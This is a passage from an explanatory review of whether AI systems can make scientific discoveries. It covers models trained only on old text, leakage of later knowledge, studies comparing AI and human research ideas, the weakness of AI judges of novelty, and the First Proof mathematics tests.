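The prompts contained strong hints. Physicists knew about the photoelectric effect before 1900, so describing it does not break the cutoff, but it does single out one important anomaly from thousands of observations. The lift is a bigger hint. Einstein used this situation to connect gravity with acceleration, so including it supplies part of the combination method as well as an ingredient. It is therefore hard to attribute the model's failure on that question to missing ingredients alone. Either the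 model could not take the next step even with the hint, or it was too weak to do physics at all.

### Models with cutoffs of 1913 and 1930

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, June 2026) presented TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters. Its training text runs from 1700 to 1913 and contains 54 billion tokens, nearly 98% of them from books in Harvard's library. Training made about two and a half passes through this text. Luo and colleagues tested the model's language skills and how well its knowledge stayed within the 1913 cutoff, but not its ability to make discoveries.

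Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released talkie, the largest historical model, in April 2026 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They suggest testing whether such a model could arrive at later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent or the abstract computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. Their announcement includes no results for either invention.

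Researchers tested whether models trained only on text from before the digital computer could learn to program. They showed the models a few short Python functions, gave them a new problem, and allowed 100 attempts. In one problem, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that decodes it. Talkie, one of the models, solved this problem by copying the encoding function and changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

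Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. The evidence is modest, because a model making small random changes to an example could well produce that change within 100 attempts. All the other correct programs were also either single lines or slight changes to the examples. Models trained on the modern web did far better, though the historical models improved slowly as they grew. The test does separate having the ideas from knowing the notation. Ciphers and subtraction were familiar long before 1930, so the models already had the ideas behind the decoding problem, and the examples supplied the unfamiliar notation.

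### Keeping later knowledge out

If a stray account of relativity leaks into a historical model's training data, the model's rediscovery of relativity does not show that it can derive the theory on its own. Such leaks are hard to prevent. Talkie can identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name some of his New Deal laws. It can also give a few details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. 张 reports that it sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly.

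Some leaks come from modern introductions and footnotes in old books, and others from wrong dates in library catalogues. Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM had information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both leaks to the way catalogues date journals. A catalogue may list a journal under the year it began, so their filter admitted recent volumes of journals founded before 1913.

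Older software for turning scanned pages into text makes so many mistakes that a model trained on its output learns only 30% as well as it would from human transcriptions, given the same amount of computation. Simple automatic cleaning raises this to about 70%. Modern AI transcribers are more accurate, but Levine and colleagues found that they sometimes insert modern facts.

Teaching a model to hold a conversation can also introduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues started with question-and-answer pairs drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then had a modern Claude model grade talkie's answers. After this training, an earlier version of talkie wrote in the list format typical of the modern web. Hla's model learned from answers that modern models wrote. Luo and colleagues were stricter and built each answer almost entirely from words in a passage written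 before 1913.

One way to detect leaks is to measure how much a description of an event surprises a model. If the model gives a text of *n* bytes the probability *p*, the surprise is

−log₂(*p*)/*n* bits per byte.

Levine and colleagues used Talkie to score nearly 5,000 event descriptions from the *New York Times*, with less expected text scoring higher. Scores rose for events after 1930, most of all for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues tested historical models on 2,344 events from Wikipedia and found a similar rise, while a modern model's scores stayed roughly flat. The cutoffs are therefore largely real, but an average over thousands of events could not reveal whether a single page about relativity had leaked into the training data.

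Luo and colleagues also asked the models directly about events. The conversational version of talkie correctly described and dated 34.5% of events before its cutoff and almost none after it, which is good evidence that little later text leaked into its training data. The best version of TypewriterLM scored only 6.2% before its cutoff and 0.1% after. Its low score on later events is weaker evidence, because the model also fails to recall most of what was certainly in its training data.

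Leaks of later text into the training data could make a model falsely appear to rediscover an idea, but they cannot explain why a model failed to rediscover one.

### What a failure would prove

A historical model might fail to find general relativity because its text lacked a necessary idea, because it had no method of combining the ideas it had, or because it was too weak to do any advanced science. The third explanation is the most likely for the present models. Luo and colleagues gave several models multiple-choice science questions written for schoolchildren, on which guessing would score about 25%.

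| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-1900** | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| **TypewriterLM** | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| **talkie** | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| **Qwen3-4B (modern)** | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Hla's model did no better than guessing on the harder questions. A model at that level would probably fail to arrive at general relativity, whatever its training text contained.

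The modern wording of such questions may explain part of the gap. Luo and colleagues rewrote 2,048 questions from a different test, about everyday activities such as cooking and fishing, in the prose of about 1800. The score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, while TypewriterLM's rose from 36.2% to 40.0%. Talkie scored 52.3% on the rewritten questions, close to Qwen3-4B's score. So talkie is better at ordinary reasoning than most modern tests suggest, but reasoning about everyday activities is very different from reasoning about physics.

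The small amount of computation used to train these models also suggests that they are weak. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. This gives about 2 × 10²² operations for talkie, 6 × 10²¹ for TypewriterLM, and 4 × 10²⁰ per pass through the text for Hla's model. In van Adrichem and colleagues' study, one family of modern models began to solve grade-school mathematics problems without hints at roughly 10²² operations. Only talkie exceeds that level, and not by much.

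To measure how much training on old text itself lowers performance, Levine and colleagues built a "modern twin" of talkie, with the same design and amount of training computation, but trained on web pages. The twin did better on average, but removing questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the difference. The two models were similar at basic language understanding and work with numbers. Levine and colleagues suspect that transcription errors and a different mix of subjects explain much of the remaining difference, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the cutoff. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) note that this problem applies to historical models generally, because no available model differs from a historical one in its cutoff alone. Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1930 doesn't solve the problem, because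 its later knowledge still influences its answers.

A better control would test models with cutoffs before and after a discovery. Luo and colleagues mention Ranke-4B, a family of historical models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. If a later model in such a family has read about general relativity and still can't use it, then the 1913 model's failure to invent it doesn't show whether that model was missing ideas. A simpler check would be to explain the equivalence of gravity and acceleration to the 1913 model and ask whether gravity should bend light. A model that can follow the theory but never propose it would be much better evidence of a missing method.

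The test may also be stricter for models than for people. Thousands of physicists had access to the same literature as Einstein, and nearly all of them would have failed the test. A model that fails in a few hundred attempts has done no worse than a typical physicist of 1911.

Larger models will make failures more informative. Levine and colleagues planned to train a model at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. They estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, which they think would be enough to match the original ChatGPT of 2022. But the supply of old text is finite, and even a model matching that ChatGPT would fall far short of the systems that now prove famous conjectures.

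### Judgement that physicists seldom wrote down

A much stronger historical model might still lack a method that physicists rarely write down. In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues divide discoveries in physics into new solutions or predictions, new equations or laws, and new principles or mathematical frameworks. They wrote in July 2026 that AI had made discoveries of the first two kinds but none of the third, which includes calculus and general relativity.

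Like Weitzman, they think that new ideas are plentiful and that the hard part is judging which ones are worth pursuing. The best physicists have a "gut feeling" for this but seldom write it down as a procedure, so models have little to learn it from. This is a claim about missing methods, and it applies equally to models with a historical cutoff, since physicists before 1911 were no more likely to record their hunches. Zahavy's view that language models cannot invent new premises would predict the same failure for a different reason.

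Shalyt and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but the evidence from historical models neither supports nor undermines it yet. Hla chose the puzzles himself, so his model never had to decide what was worth pursuing. It failed at the later step of explaining a chosen puzzle.

Shalyt and colleagues suggest two tests of a system's ability to build theories. One is whether it can rediscover a real theory developed after its training text ends, and the other is whether it can find the laws of an artificial world that researchers have designed. If AI systems passed both tests but still produced no comparable theory of the real world, the reason might be that the remaining laws of physics are too complicated, or impossible to test with any experiment people can build.

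An artificial world has the advantage that no text about it can leak into a model's training data. 张 describes an experiment of this kind by the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues, who gave a model of orbital mechanics many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits, but despite the plentiful data it produced a different, wrong law for each system and never found the single law behind them. A language model might do better, since it could also draw on what physicists have written about forces and simplicity. Mullainathan thinks a successful AI scientist would need existing human knowledge and an ability to manipulate mathematical objects, as well as data.

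### Removing one concept from modern data

Historical models are weak mainly because a cutoff removes a century of text to hide one theory. Under a proposal from an online forum, researchers would remove much less, stripping every mention of angular momentum from a modern training set but keeping the material on ordinary momentum and rotation. They would then give the model some examples and time to think, and test whether it could answer questions about angular momentum correctly.

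The person who suggested this wanted a concept that was new to the model. A category such as "red and smaller than a microwave" would be easy to learn, because it only joins two familiar properties. Angular momentum, by contrast, is a new quantity that explains why a spinning skater speeds up when she pulls in her arms.

This design would largely solve the problem of low capacity, because the model could be as large as any other and would still know modern mathematics. If the model failed, researchers could compare it with an otherwise identical model trained on the complete data. But a model that learned the concept from examples would not have invented it, so a test of discovery would have to leave those examples out.

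Deciding what to remove from the training text would be difficult. Kepler's second law, that a line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, is equivalent to conservation of the planet's angular momentum. Keeping the law would nearly give the answer away, but deleting it would remove an ingredient that physicists had. Conservation of angular momentum also appears unnamed in descriptions of gyroscopes, bicycles and atoms. Each concept tested this way would also require a new round of pretraining. Unlearning, which Zhao and colleagues used on algorithms, approximates this removal with less compute, but some of the suppressed knowledge may survive.

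### Hiding the names of a known discovery

The easiest approach is to disguise the question without changing the model. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues turn landmark discoveries into puzzles that omit the terms of their field, so that a model has to work out the solution instead of recognising it. A test in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (October 2026) shows how much such a disguise can matter and how easily it can fail.

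The test was about reinterpretation, which means explaining the same observations with a different description of what underlies them. A language model with 20 billion parameters had to identify which of two explanations was the reinterpretation. Three of the five cases came from history. One paired dark energy with dust as the reason distant exploding stars look dim. Another paired relativity with Hendrik Lorentz's theory of an undetectable aether. The third paired Shechtman's quasicrystals with the chemist Linus Pauling's view that the strange pattern Shechtman observed came from ordinary crystals grown together. The researchers constructed the other two.

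They presented each case 12 times with its real names, 12 times with every name replaced, and 12 times with every name replaced and without the statistics on how well each candidate fitted the data. Guessing would score 50%.

| Case | Real names | Names hidden | Names and statistics hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dark energy or dust** | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| **Relativity or the aether** | 100% | 100% | 100% |
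| **Quasicrystals or ordinary crystals** | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| **Two constructed cases** | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| **All five** | 87% | 48% | 53% |

Relativity survived because of its algebra. The equations contain the factor

1/√(1 − *v*²),

where *v* is a speed measured as a fraction of the speed of light. Replacing *v* with another letter leaves the shape of the formula unchanged, and a model that has read physics textbooks will have encountered that shape many times. So the 100% score is probably a failure of the disguise, and anyone who tests a modern model on relativity will face the same problem.

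*Null Controls* concludes that on these cases the model behaved as if it were recalling the answer rather than judging the candidates. The two constructed cases complicate that conclusion, because they have no history for the model to recall, yet its accuracy on them fell from 83% to 25% without the names. Names like "temperature" and "pressure" also tell a reader a lot about how the quantities should behave, and that information is lost when they become *x* and *y*. Hiding the names may therefore remove information the model needs for judging, as well as the cue that lets it recall the answer. Five cases, even repeated many times, are too few to show how much each effect contributed.

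### An AI in ancient Babylon

In *All the math we will not see*, the mathematician Alessandro Della Corte (2026) moves the historical cutoff much further back. He imagines Babylon in 600 BC with today's AI technology, but with only Babylonian and Egyptian mathematics to train on. He doubts that anyone would expect this AI to produce Archimedes' results on how floating bodies balance. He also doubts that many people would expect an AI trained on the mathematics of 1550 to invent set-theoretic forcing, the technique Paul Cohen used in 1963 to prove that the usual axioms cannot settle certain questions about infinite sets. Yet many people are confident that today's AI could take over mathematics from here. Della Corte thinks they underestimate how different future mathematics will be because they haven't seen it.

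Della Corte's explanation is mostly that language models lack ingredients mathematicians use. Mathematicians draw on existing mathematics, stimuli from the world outside it, and some internal effort that nobody understands well. For example, map-making led to new geometry, and the study of heat led to Fourier analysis. A language model is trained on far more mathematics than any person has read, but Della Corte thinks it receives almost nothing from the world. He also expects the internal effort to work differently in a machine.

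The thought experiment compares one AI with more than two thousand years of human history. No Babylonian could have invented forcing either. People reached it by building on one another's results and working on new practical problems. A fairer version would let the Babylonian AI add its own theorems to its training data, generation after generation, and keep giving it problems from surveyors, sailors and engineers. The AI would then no longer be limited to what people knew in 600 BC, though no one knows whether it would reach forcing.

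Della Corte accepts that AI will keep producing results of the highest technical difficulty, so the recent proofs of famous conjectures don't contradict him. He also allows that AI may one day propose new paradigms. He worries mainly that its mathematics would differ from what people would otherwise have created, and that mathematics will become less varied if everyone relies on the same few tools. A rediscovery test can't measure that loss, because it checks only for discoveries that people have already made. A model trained on text from before 1911 might explain gravity in a way that nobody has thought of, but it would pass the Einstein test only if the examiners could show that its theory was equivalent to Einstein's or better.

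## How AI research ideas compare with human ones

Several groups have looked in other fields for the narrowing that Della Corte fears in mathematics. They give models the same literature that scientists had, collect thousands of the models' ideas and compare them with the ideas the scientists published. A large sample matters because a single idea can look original even when the model proposes something similar every time.

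### A preference for building bridges

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) started with 11,683 papers from three machine-learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*. They used a language model to help reduce each paper to a motivation and a method, and identify four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it. Nine models then proposed their own ideas based on the titles and abstracts of those earlier works.

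Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, gave every idea two labels. The first was one of seven *opportunity patterns*, the kinds of gap that make an idea worth pursuing: a contradiction, a missing explanation, a mismatch of scope, a lack of evidence, disconnected literatures, a risk of failure or a shortage of resources. The second was one of seven *method paradigms*: synthesis of existing approaches, wider scope, greater robustness, formal derivation, empirical mapping, building something or optimisation. The model's labels agreed closely with those of two of the researchers on 150 test papers.

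| | Published papers | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| **Motivated by bridging disconnected work** | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| **Synthesis as the method** | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| **Entropy of opportunities** | 0.926 | 0.550–0.758 |
| **Entropy of methods** | 0.920 | 0.723–0.879 |

*Normalised entropy* measures how evenly the ideas are spread over the seven labels. If a share *p* of the ideas has a given label, it is

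−Σ *p* log₂(*p*) / log₂(7),

where the sum runs over the labels. The result is 1 if all seven labels are equally common and 0 if every idea has the same one. On this measure, the models' motivations were about as varied as three or four equally common kinds would be, compared with about six for the published papers.

Chen and colleagues also summarised each idea in a sentence and counted the main verbs. "Integrate" was the main verb for 34.2% of the ideas from two of the models and 2.35% of the human ones. "Replace" was the main verb for 0.92% of the models' ideas and 9.13% of the human ones. People more often replaced a weak component or separated two mechanisms that earlier work had confused.

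Some of this gap may come from the study's design. Showing a model several papers and asking it for gaps across them encourages it to connect them, although the preference persisted when the prompt was reworded. The lists of inspirations were also reconstructed. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), a project that asks lead authors what actually influenced them, points out that a finished paper can't fully show why earlier work mattered. And each model is a single source, whereas the human ideas came from thousands of teams with different habits. Using several models might not help much, because ideas from two models for the same paper were more alike (0.83 on a similarity scale) than either model's were to the human idea (0.72 and 0.78).

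Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, found a kind of idea that models hardly ever propose. They extracted unsolved puzzles from preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and had 26 models suggest hypotheses. The scientists who wrote the preprints then rated suggestions based on their own papers. 6,749 scientists took part, and 25,139 sets of ratings remained after the team removed careless responses.

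The models rarely proposed one kind of hypothesis, the *null hypothesis*, which in this study predicts that an expected effect is absent, such as that a popular supplement does not improve memory. The human authors proposed one in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors proposed one, none of the models did. The authors may have had preliminary results that pointed to no effect, which were not available to the models.

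Bao and colleagues found that, apart from null hypotheses, models that reason step by step before answering proposed hypotheses as varied as the human authors' own, while other models' hypotheses clustered together. This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues, who found that turning on step-by-step reasoning narrowed the range of ideas. The share of ideas that used bridging, or joining two things, rose from 49.7% to 71.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 52.2% to 59.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the only two models they tested this way. But Bao and colleagues measured how far apart the hypotheses were in meaning, while Chen and colleagues counted kinds of idea. Both results could be right, because ideas about very different subjects can all be formed by bridging.

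### Habit or missing ingredients?

A lack of published material is unlikely to explain the bridging habit, since the models received the works that had probably inspired the human idea. When two models worked from summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts, their ideas moved slightly further from the human pattern. But the researchers also had knowledge that no paper contained, such as the results of failed experiments and advice from colleagues, which may have helped them see which component to replace.

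The best evidence that habit matters comes from *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026). The researchers broke 16,068 papers about language models into 273 recurring *idea atoms*, each a short description of a technique or mechanism. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the whole list and asked each model 300 times to pick three atoms that would make a novel and feasible project. They then calculated the effective number of distinct ideas in each set of 300, counting ideas that shared atoms as partly the same.

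| | Effective number of distinct ideas |
|---|---|
| **Claude, 300 separate requests** | 56.5 |
| **Claude, all 300 in one request** | 197.9 |
| **Gemini, 300 separate requests** | 97.4 |
| **Gemini, all 300 in one request** | 182.7 |
| **Random choice** | 250.4 |

Every row used the same ingredients. Claude's ideas became more than three times as varied only because it could see its earlier choices. With separate requests, it started afresh each time and kept returning to the same combinations.

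Training could easily produce such a habit. Pretraining favours common continuations, and Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can narrow a model's range further. A model can therefore have learned an unusual approach and almost never propose it. Later training may not explain the shortage of null hypotheses, because Bao and colleagues found that base models did not consistently propose more of them than models with later training. The cause may instead be the scarcity of negative results in the literature.

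Breaking the habit does not guarantee better ideas. Random choice gave the most variety of all, and nobody rated the ideas that Claude and Gemini produced in a single request. Artiles and colleagues tried to get variety and good sense together by giving each combination two scores. *Coherence* measures how plausibly its atoms would occur in one paper. *Availability* measures how close it is to the past work of some group of researchers. After putting both on a common scale, they ranked all 3.35 million combinations of three atoms by

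(1 − β) × coherence − β × availability,

with β = 0.7. The top combinations are what they call *alien* directions, which make sense but which researchers are unlikely to think of. The best 300 were equivalent to 225.2 distinct ideas. Ten paid raters gave ten of them the same average score as ten of Claude's separately requested ideas (4.03), but random combinations, which the same model had also written up as proposals, were close behind at 3.75. So few ideas cannot show whether the method improves quality.

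In a more informative test, the researchers rebuilt the system using only papers from before 2025 and had it rank 1.14 million combinations. When it ranked by coherence alone, its top 10,000 included 762 of the 2,424 combinations that appeared in 2025 papers, whereas a random selection would have included about 21. Only 29 of the 762 joined atoms that had never all occurred in the same paper before. Setting β to 0.4 raised the 29 to 40 but cut the total to 453, and at β = 0.9 the system found none.

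The falling total does not show that the alien ideas were bad, because one year is a short time to test directions that researchers are unlikely to take. But the method can only rearrange atoms from existing papers, so it would not help with a problem that needs a new concept. Two of the researchers co-founded a company that sells tools for finding research ideas.

### From a problem to an approach

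Even with a good range of ideas, a model must turn a problem into a workable approach. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchBench*, divide this process into finding inspirations, composing a hypothesis from them and ranking the candidates. Their example is backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, which applies the chain rule from calculus to a model made of several layers of logistic regression. If a hypothesis needs *k* inspirations, the probability of reaching it is roughly the product, over all *k* steps, of

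P(find the next inspiration) × P(compose it into the hypothesis).

This is the toy model's *r* × *a*, repeated at each step. Liu and colleagues tested the three tasks separately, using 1,386 papers from 12 disciplines, all published in 2024 or later:

- *Finding inspirations.* The model saw about 75 papers, two or three of which had inspired the real work, and picked three. GPT-4o did best, finding 45.7% of the real inspirations. Random picks would find about 4%.
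- *Composing a hypothesis.* The model received the real inspirations, and its hypothesis earned points for covering the key points of the published one. Scores ranged from 42.6% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 57.5% for Qwen Plus.
- *Ranking.* The model chose between the published hypothesis and machine-written alternatives, one pair at a time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 81.6% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 81.0%, but seven of the eleven models scored below 50%, the level of guessing.

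Ranking was the weakest step for most of the models, and Llama-3.1-70B did worst at it, scoring 38.1%. DeepSeek-V3 seems to have been weaker at composing (53.8%) than at ranking, though the scales are not strictly comparable. Many models preferred whichever hypothesis came first, but order cannot explain every error, because Llama-3.1-70B chose the machine-written hypothesis in both orders for 53% of the pairs.

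Stronger models were much better at ranking, but success at finding inspirations levelled off at around 45% regardless of the model. Liu and colleagues blame this on training data that contain few links between fields. All of these models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

Yang and Bing (2026) tried to improve the first two steps through training in *MOOSE-Star*. They argue that learning to go straight from a problem to a hypothesis is very hard because three inspirations from 10 million papers can form 10²¹ sequences. Looking for one inspiration at a time reduces the search to about 30 million candidates. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to pick the right inspiration from 15 papers and, separately, to add a given inspiration to a hypothesis. The model came close to frontier models at finding inspirations but was clearly behind them at composing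 hypotheses. Choosing among 15 papers is far easier than searching a whole literature, so the test may overstate how well the model finds inspirations.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in more than 90,000 proposals by six models. The models searched the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computing research and wrote proposals, which the researchers compared with papers published from January to August 2026. The literature cited in the proposals was about 26% as similar to that cited in the 2026 papers as those papers' citations were to one another. For ideas, the figure was about 18%.

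In one area, automated research, DeepSeek-V4-Flash received assigned topics and could read proposals from an earlier round. It covered nearly all the tasks people worked on and nearly all their methods. But its pairings of task and method covered only about half of the human ones, weighted by how often people used them. It used more distinct pairings than the human papers did (3,441 against 2,871), so it was combining the same tasks and methods in different ways.

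Some language models are built from many sub-networks called experts, only a few of which process each token. Loading an expert that is not in fast memory causes delays. A 2026 paper describes retraining the component that selects experts so that it favours recently used ones. One proposal by Qwen3.8-27B was to leave the network unchanged and try to predict which experts to load early. Another proposal by the same model matched the human approach.

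Agreement with human papers is a poor measure of quality, since Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but received the lowest ratings from expert reviewers. Most of the six models were small or fast versions, much less capable than the systems that solve famous problems, so a frontier model might do much better.

A model can also solve a research problem differently from the published paper. Mishra and colleagues removed the solutions from 1,214 papers accepted by a 2025 machine-learning conference and asked models to solve the problems from memory, with rounds of criticism and revision. They report that a language-model judge accepted the best model's solutions for over 70% of the problems. That model was GPT-OSS-120B. At most about 19% matched the published approach.

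Twenty experts then compared models' solutions with human ones for problems from 2026 submissions, without knowing which was which. Excluding ties, they judged the model's solution more likely to solve the problem in 73.5% of comparisons and more original in 65.2%. The low rate of matches is some evidence that the models were not reproducing memorised papers. But the experts often disagreed with one another, and nobody implemented any of the solutions.

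One failure in that study looks like a missing method of combining ideas. The problem was how to speed up AI agents that work one step at a time. The published solution borrowed *speculative execution* from computer processors, which begin likely next steps before knowing whether they will be needed. Two models instead suggested routine improvements such as storing earlier results. Speculative execution is in computer-architecture textbooks, so the models had almost certainly read about it, but they did not connect it with the problem. Schapiro and colleagues found that models associate distant things more easily than they merge them, but this does not explain the failure here, because the models did not make the association in the first place.

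### What happens when people carry out the ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested whether promising ideas lead to good research. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea about language processing, either from a human expert or from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each researcher spent an average of 103 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper. Other experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. The table compares their scores, out of 10, with the scores reviewers gave the ideas beforehand.

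| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Novelty** | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| **Excitement** | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| **Effectiveness** | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| **Overall** | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas started with higher scores than the human ideas on every measure but finished with lower ones. Their scores fell significantly more, but the final human lead is not statistically significant when each idea is counted once, because there were only 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones. The results are still a reason to discount the favourable ratings in Mishra and colleagues' study, because experts gave those ratings before anyone had tried the solutions.

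Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and newer models may have better ideas, but the evidence for this is limited. Eleven reviewers in Zhong and colleagues' study rated 192 documents without knowing their source. On a 100-point scale, the AI proposals trailed the 2026 papers by only 4 points for presentation but by 20 for expected success. The gap in expected success was largest, at 26 points, for proposals unlike any human paper, which suggests that most of these were not good ideas people had overlooked. However, the human documents described work that had already succeeded well enough to become a paper, an advantage the human ideas in Si and colleagues' experiment lacked.

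Carrying out ideas automatically may bring back the narrowness that careful sampling removed. Artiles and colleagues ran 40 ideas through an automated system that refined each one, ran experiments and wrote a report. Two of Claude's ten original ideas concerned interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, but eight of the ten resulting reports did. None of the ten alien ideas shifted toward interpretability.

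### Can models judge novelty?

A model's ability to generate thousands of ideas is of limited use if people must assess every one. Many studies therefore use language models as judges, but they seem especially poor at assessing novelty.

Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, reconstructed 1,434 research questions from 746 computer-science papers and had models write alternatives from the same background. In 50 cases, two human experts and two model judges chose the less obvious of two questions, the original and the best of five by GPT-5.5. One expert chose the original in 78% of cases and the other in 56%. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose GPT-5.5's question in 82% of cases, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 52%.

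The format helped GPT-5.5, which had five chances to beat a single human question. A judge that gave random scores without ties would have favoured one of GPT-5.5's five 83% of the time, so Gemini's figure may reflect little more than chance. But this advantage can't explain why the experts tended to prefer the human question. They said many of GPT-5.5's questions had the form of a research gap but were narrow and tied too closely to the background papers. The two experts agreed in only 60% of cases, so non-obviousness is hard for people to judge too.

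Bao and colleagues found the same bias with different models. DeepSeek-R1 gave machine-written hypotheses an average novelty score of 7.30 out of 9 and the authors' own hypotheses 6.20. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. No judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any measure, largely because the judges rated almost everything as fairly good, while the scientists gave weak ideas low scores. Prompting the judges to use extreme scores hardly changed this.

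Judges may do better when they can see results. When GPT-5.5 compared finished reports in Artiles and colleagues' study, it agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 58% of the time. That test used only ten pairs of reports.

Models can also learn to judge ideas better. Bao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, on the scientists' ratings. Given two new biology hypotheses rated by the same scientist, it picked the one the scientist considered more novel 69% of the time. The best existing model of human preferences did so 49% of the time, no better than guessing. For comparison, reviewers at 46 conferences agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time, though they were judging whole papers rather than hypotheses.

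This suggests that a model can learn some scientific judgement from examples, even if scientists never write down how they judge. But a model trained this way learns the preferences of today's scientists, who in this study were more willing to pursue hypotheses that seemed likely to be true and resembled their own work. It might therefore reject the same unusual ideas they would.

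## Tests on unpublished problems in mathematics and physics

Experts often disagree about whether a research idea is good, but they mostly agree about whether a proof is correct. Some mathematicians and physicists have therefore tested AI systems on problems that they have solved but not published. A model can't have memorised the answer, and the human solution shows one sufficient set of ideas and one method of combining them. Problems that nobody has solved, such as those in a collection kept by the research group Epoch AI, have no human solution to compare with a model's attempt. Even when a human solution exists, a model may find another route that needs different ideas.

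### The second First Proof round

First Proof is a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on their own unpublished results. In February 2026 they posted ten problems online and let anyone try them. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that AI systems solved at least six, but that the organisers could not always tell how much people had helped.

The organisers ran the second round of tests themselves, in June 2026. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules. Each of the ten problems had a human proof of at most eight pages. The contributors wrote down in advance what was new about their proof, how it worked and how long it had taken them. The organisers also let several ordinary models try each candidate problem for up to 30 minutes, and these models solved none of the ten that went into the test.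 Two other candidates were excluded because a model had found published results that nearly settled them.

Each of the four competing systems then had 24 hours to work on all ten problems without human help. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone. The other three were *harnesses*, programs that call models many times and have them check and revise the work. Two or three expert referees from a pool of 30 graded each anonymised solution. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, meaning the referee would trust a mathematician in the field to fix any error without a second review.

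| System | Main model | Solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus)** | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| **Moonshot (UCLA)** | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| **ChatGPT 5.5 Pro** | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| **Momus (Princeton)** | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

Server errors prevented ProofCouncil from producing anything on problem 6, which the organisers thought it might well have solved otherwise. Timeouts also corrupted some of Momus's work. Together, the four systems solved seven problems, and none of them solved problems 4, 8 or 10.

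### A missing idea or unfinished details?

*Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) quotes Johannes Schmitt, who helped build ProofCouncil, on the reasons for the three failures. He said that in some cases the systems lacked "one more critical and unexpected idea" that the human solution used, and that in others they had the right approach but did not get through all the details.

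Problem 4 fits the first description. It came from the geometer Larry Guth and concerns maps that wrap one four-dimensional box around another without increasing the area of any surface. The task was to prove a limit on the sizes of the two boxes. ProofCouncil made real progress, but a referee wrote that its attempt lacked the most novel idea in Guth's solution. The attempt reduced the problem to a complicated inequality and gave no reason to believe it. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the answer from a theorem it attributed to one of Guth's earlier papers, but the theorem was essentially the one it had to prove and does not appear in that paper.

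Guth's account suggests that the missing idea was more a method than an ingredient. He took a rectangle inside the target box, found everything that maps onto it, and studied the space around that set. He then used tools that were mostly in the literature already. The models could have learned about these tools in training but did not apply them there.

Problems 8 and 10 fit Schmitt's second description, at least on the surface. Problem 8 is to determine whether a symmetry of a structure built from a *matroid*, an abstract description of independence, extends to a larger structure containing it. The contributors had predicted that an advanced AI system would probably guess the answer and construct the right map, but have more trouble verifying that the map works. ProofCouncil went wrong at the verification, where it cited two papers for the key fact, one of which proves only a special case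 while the other is irrelevant. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote only a vague paragraph about standard arguments for the crucial step.

Both systems had a workable strategy for problem 10, which is about operator algebras built from graphs. One referee estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to repair ProofCouncil's proof. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a paper for the main technical result but did not explain how to apply it.

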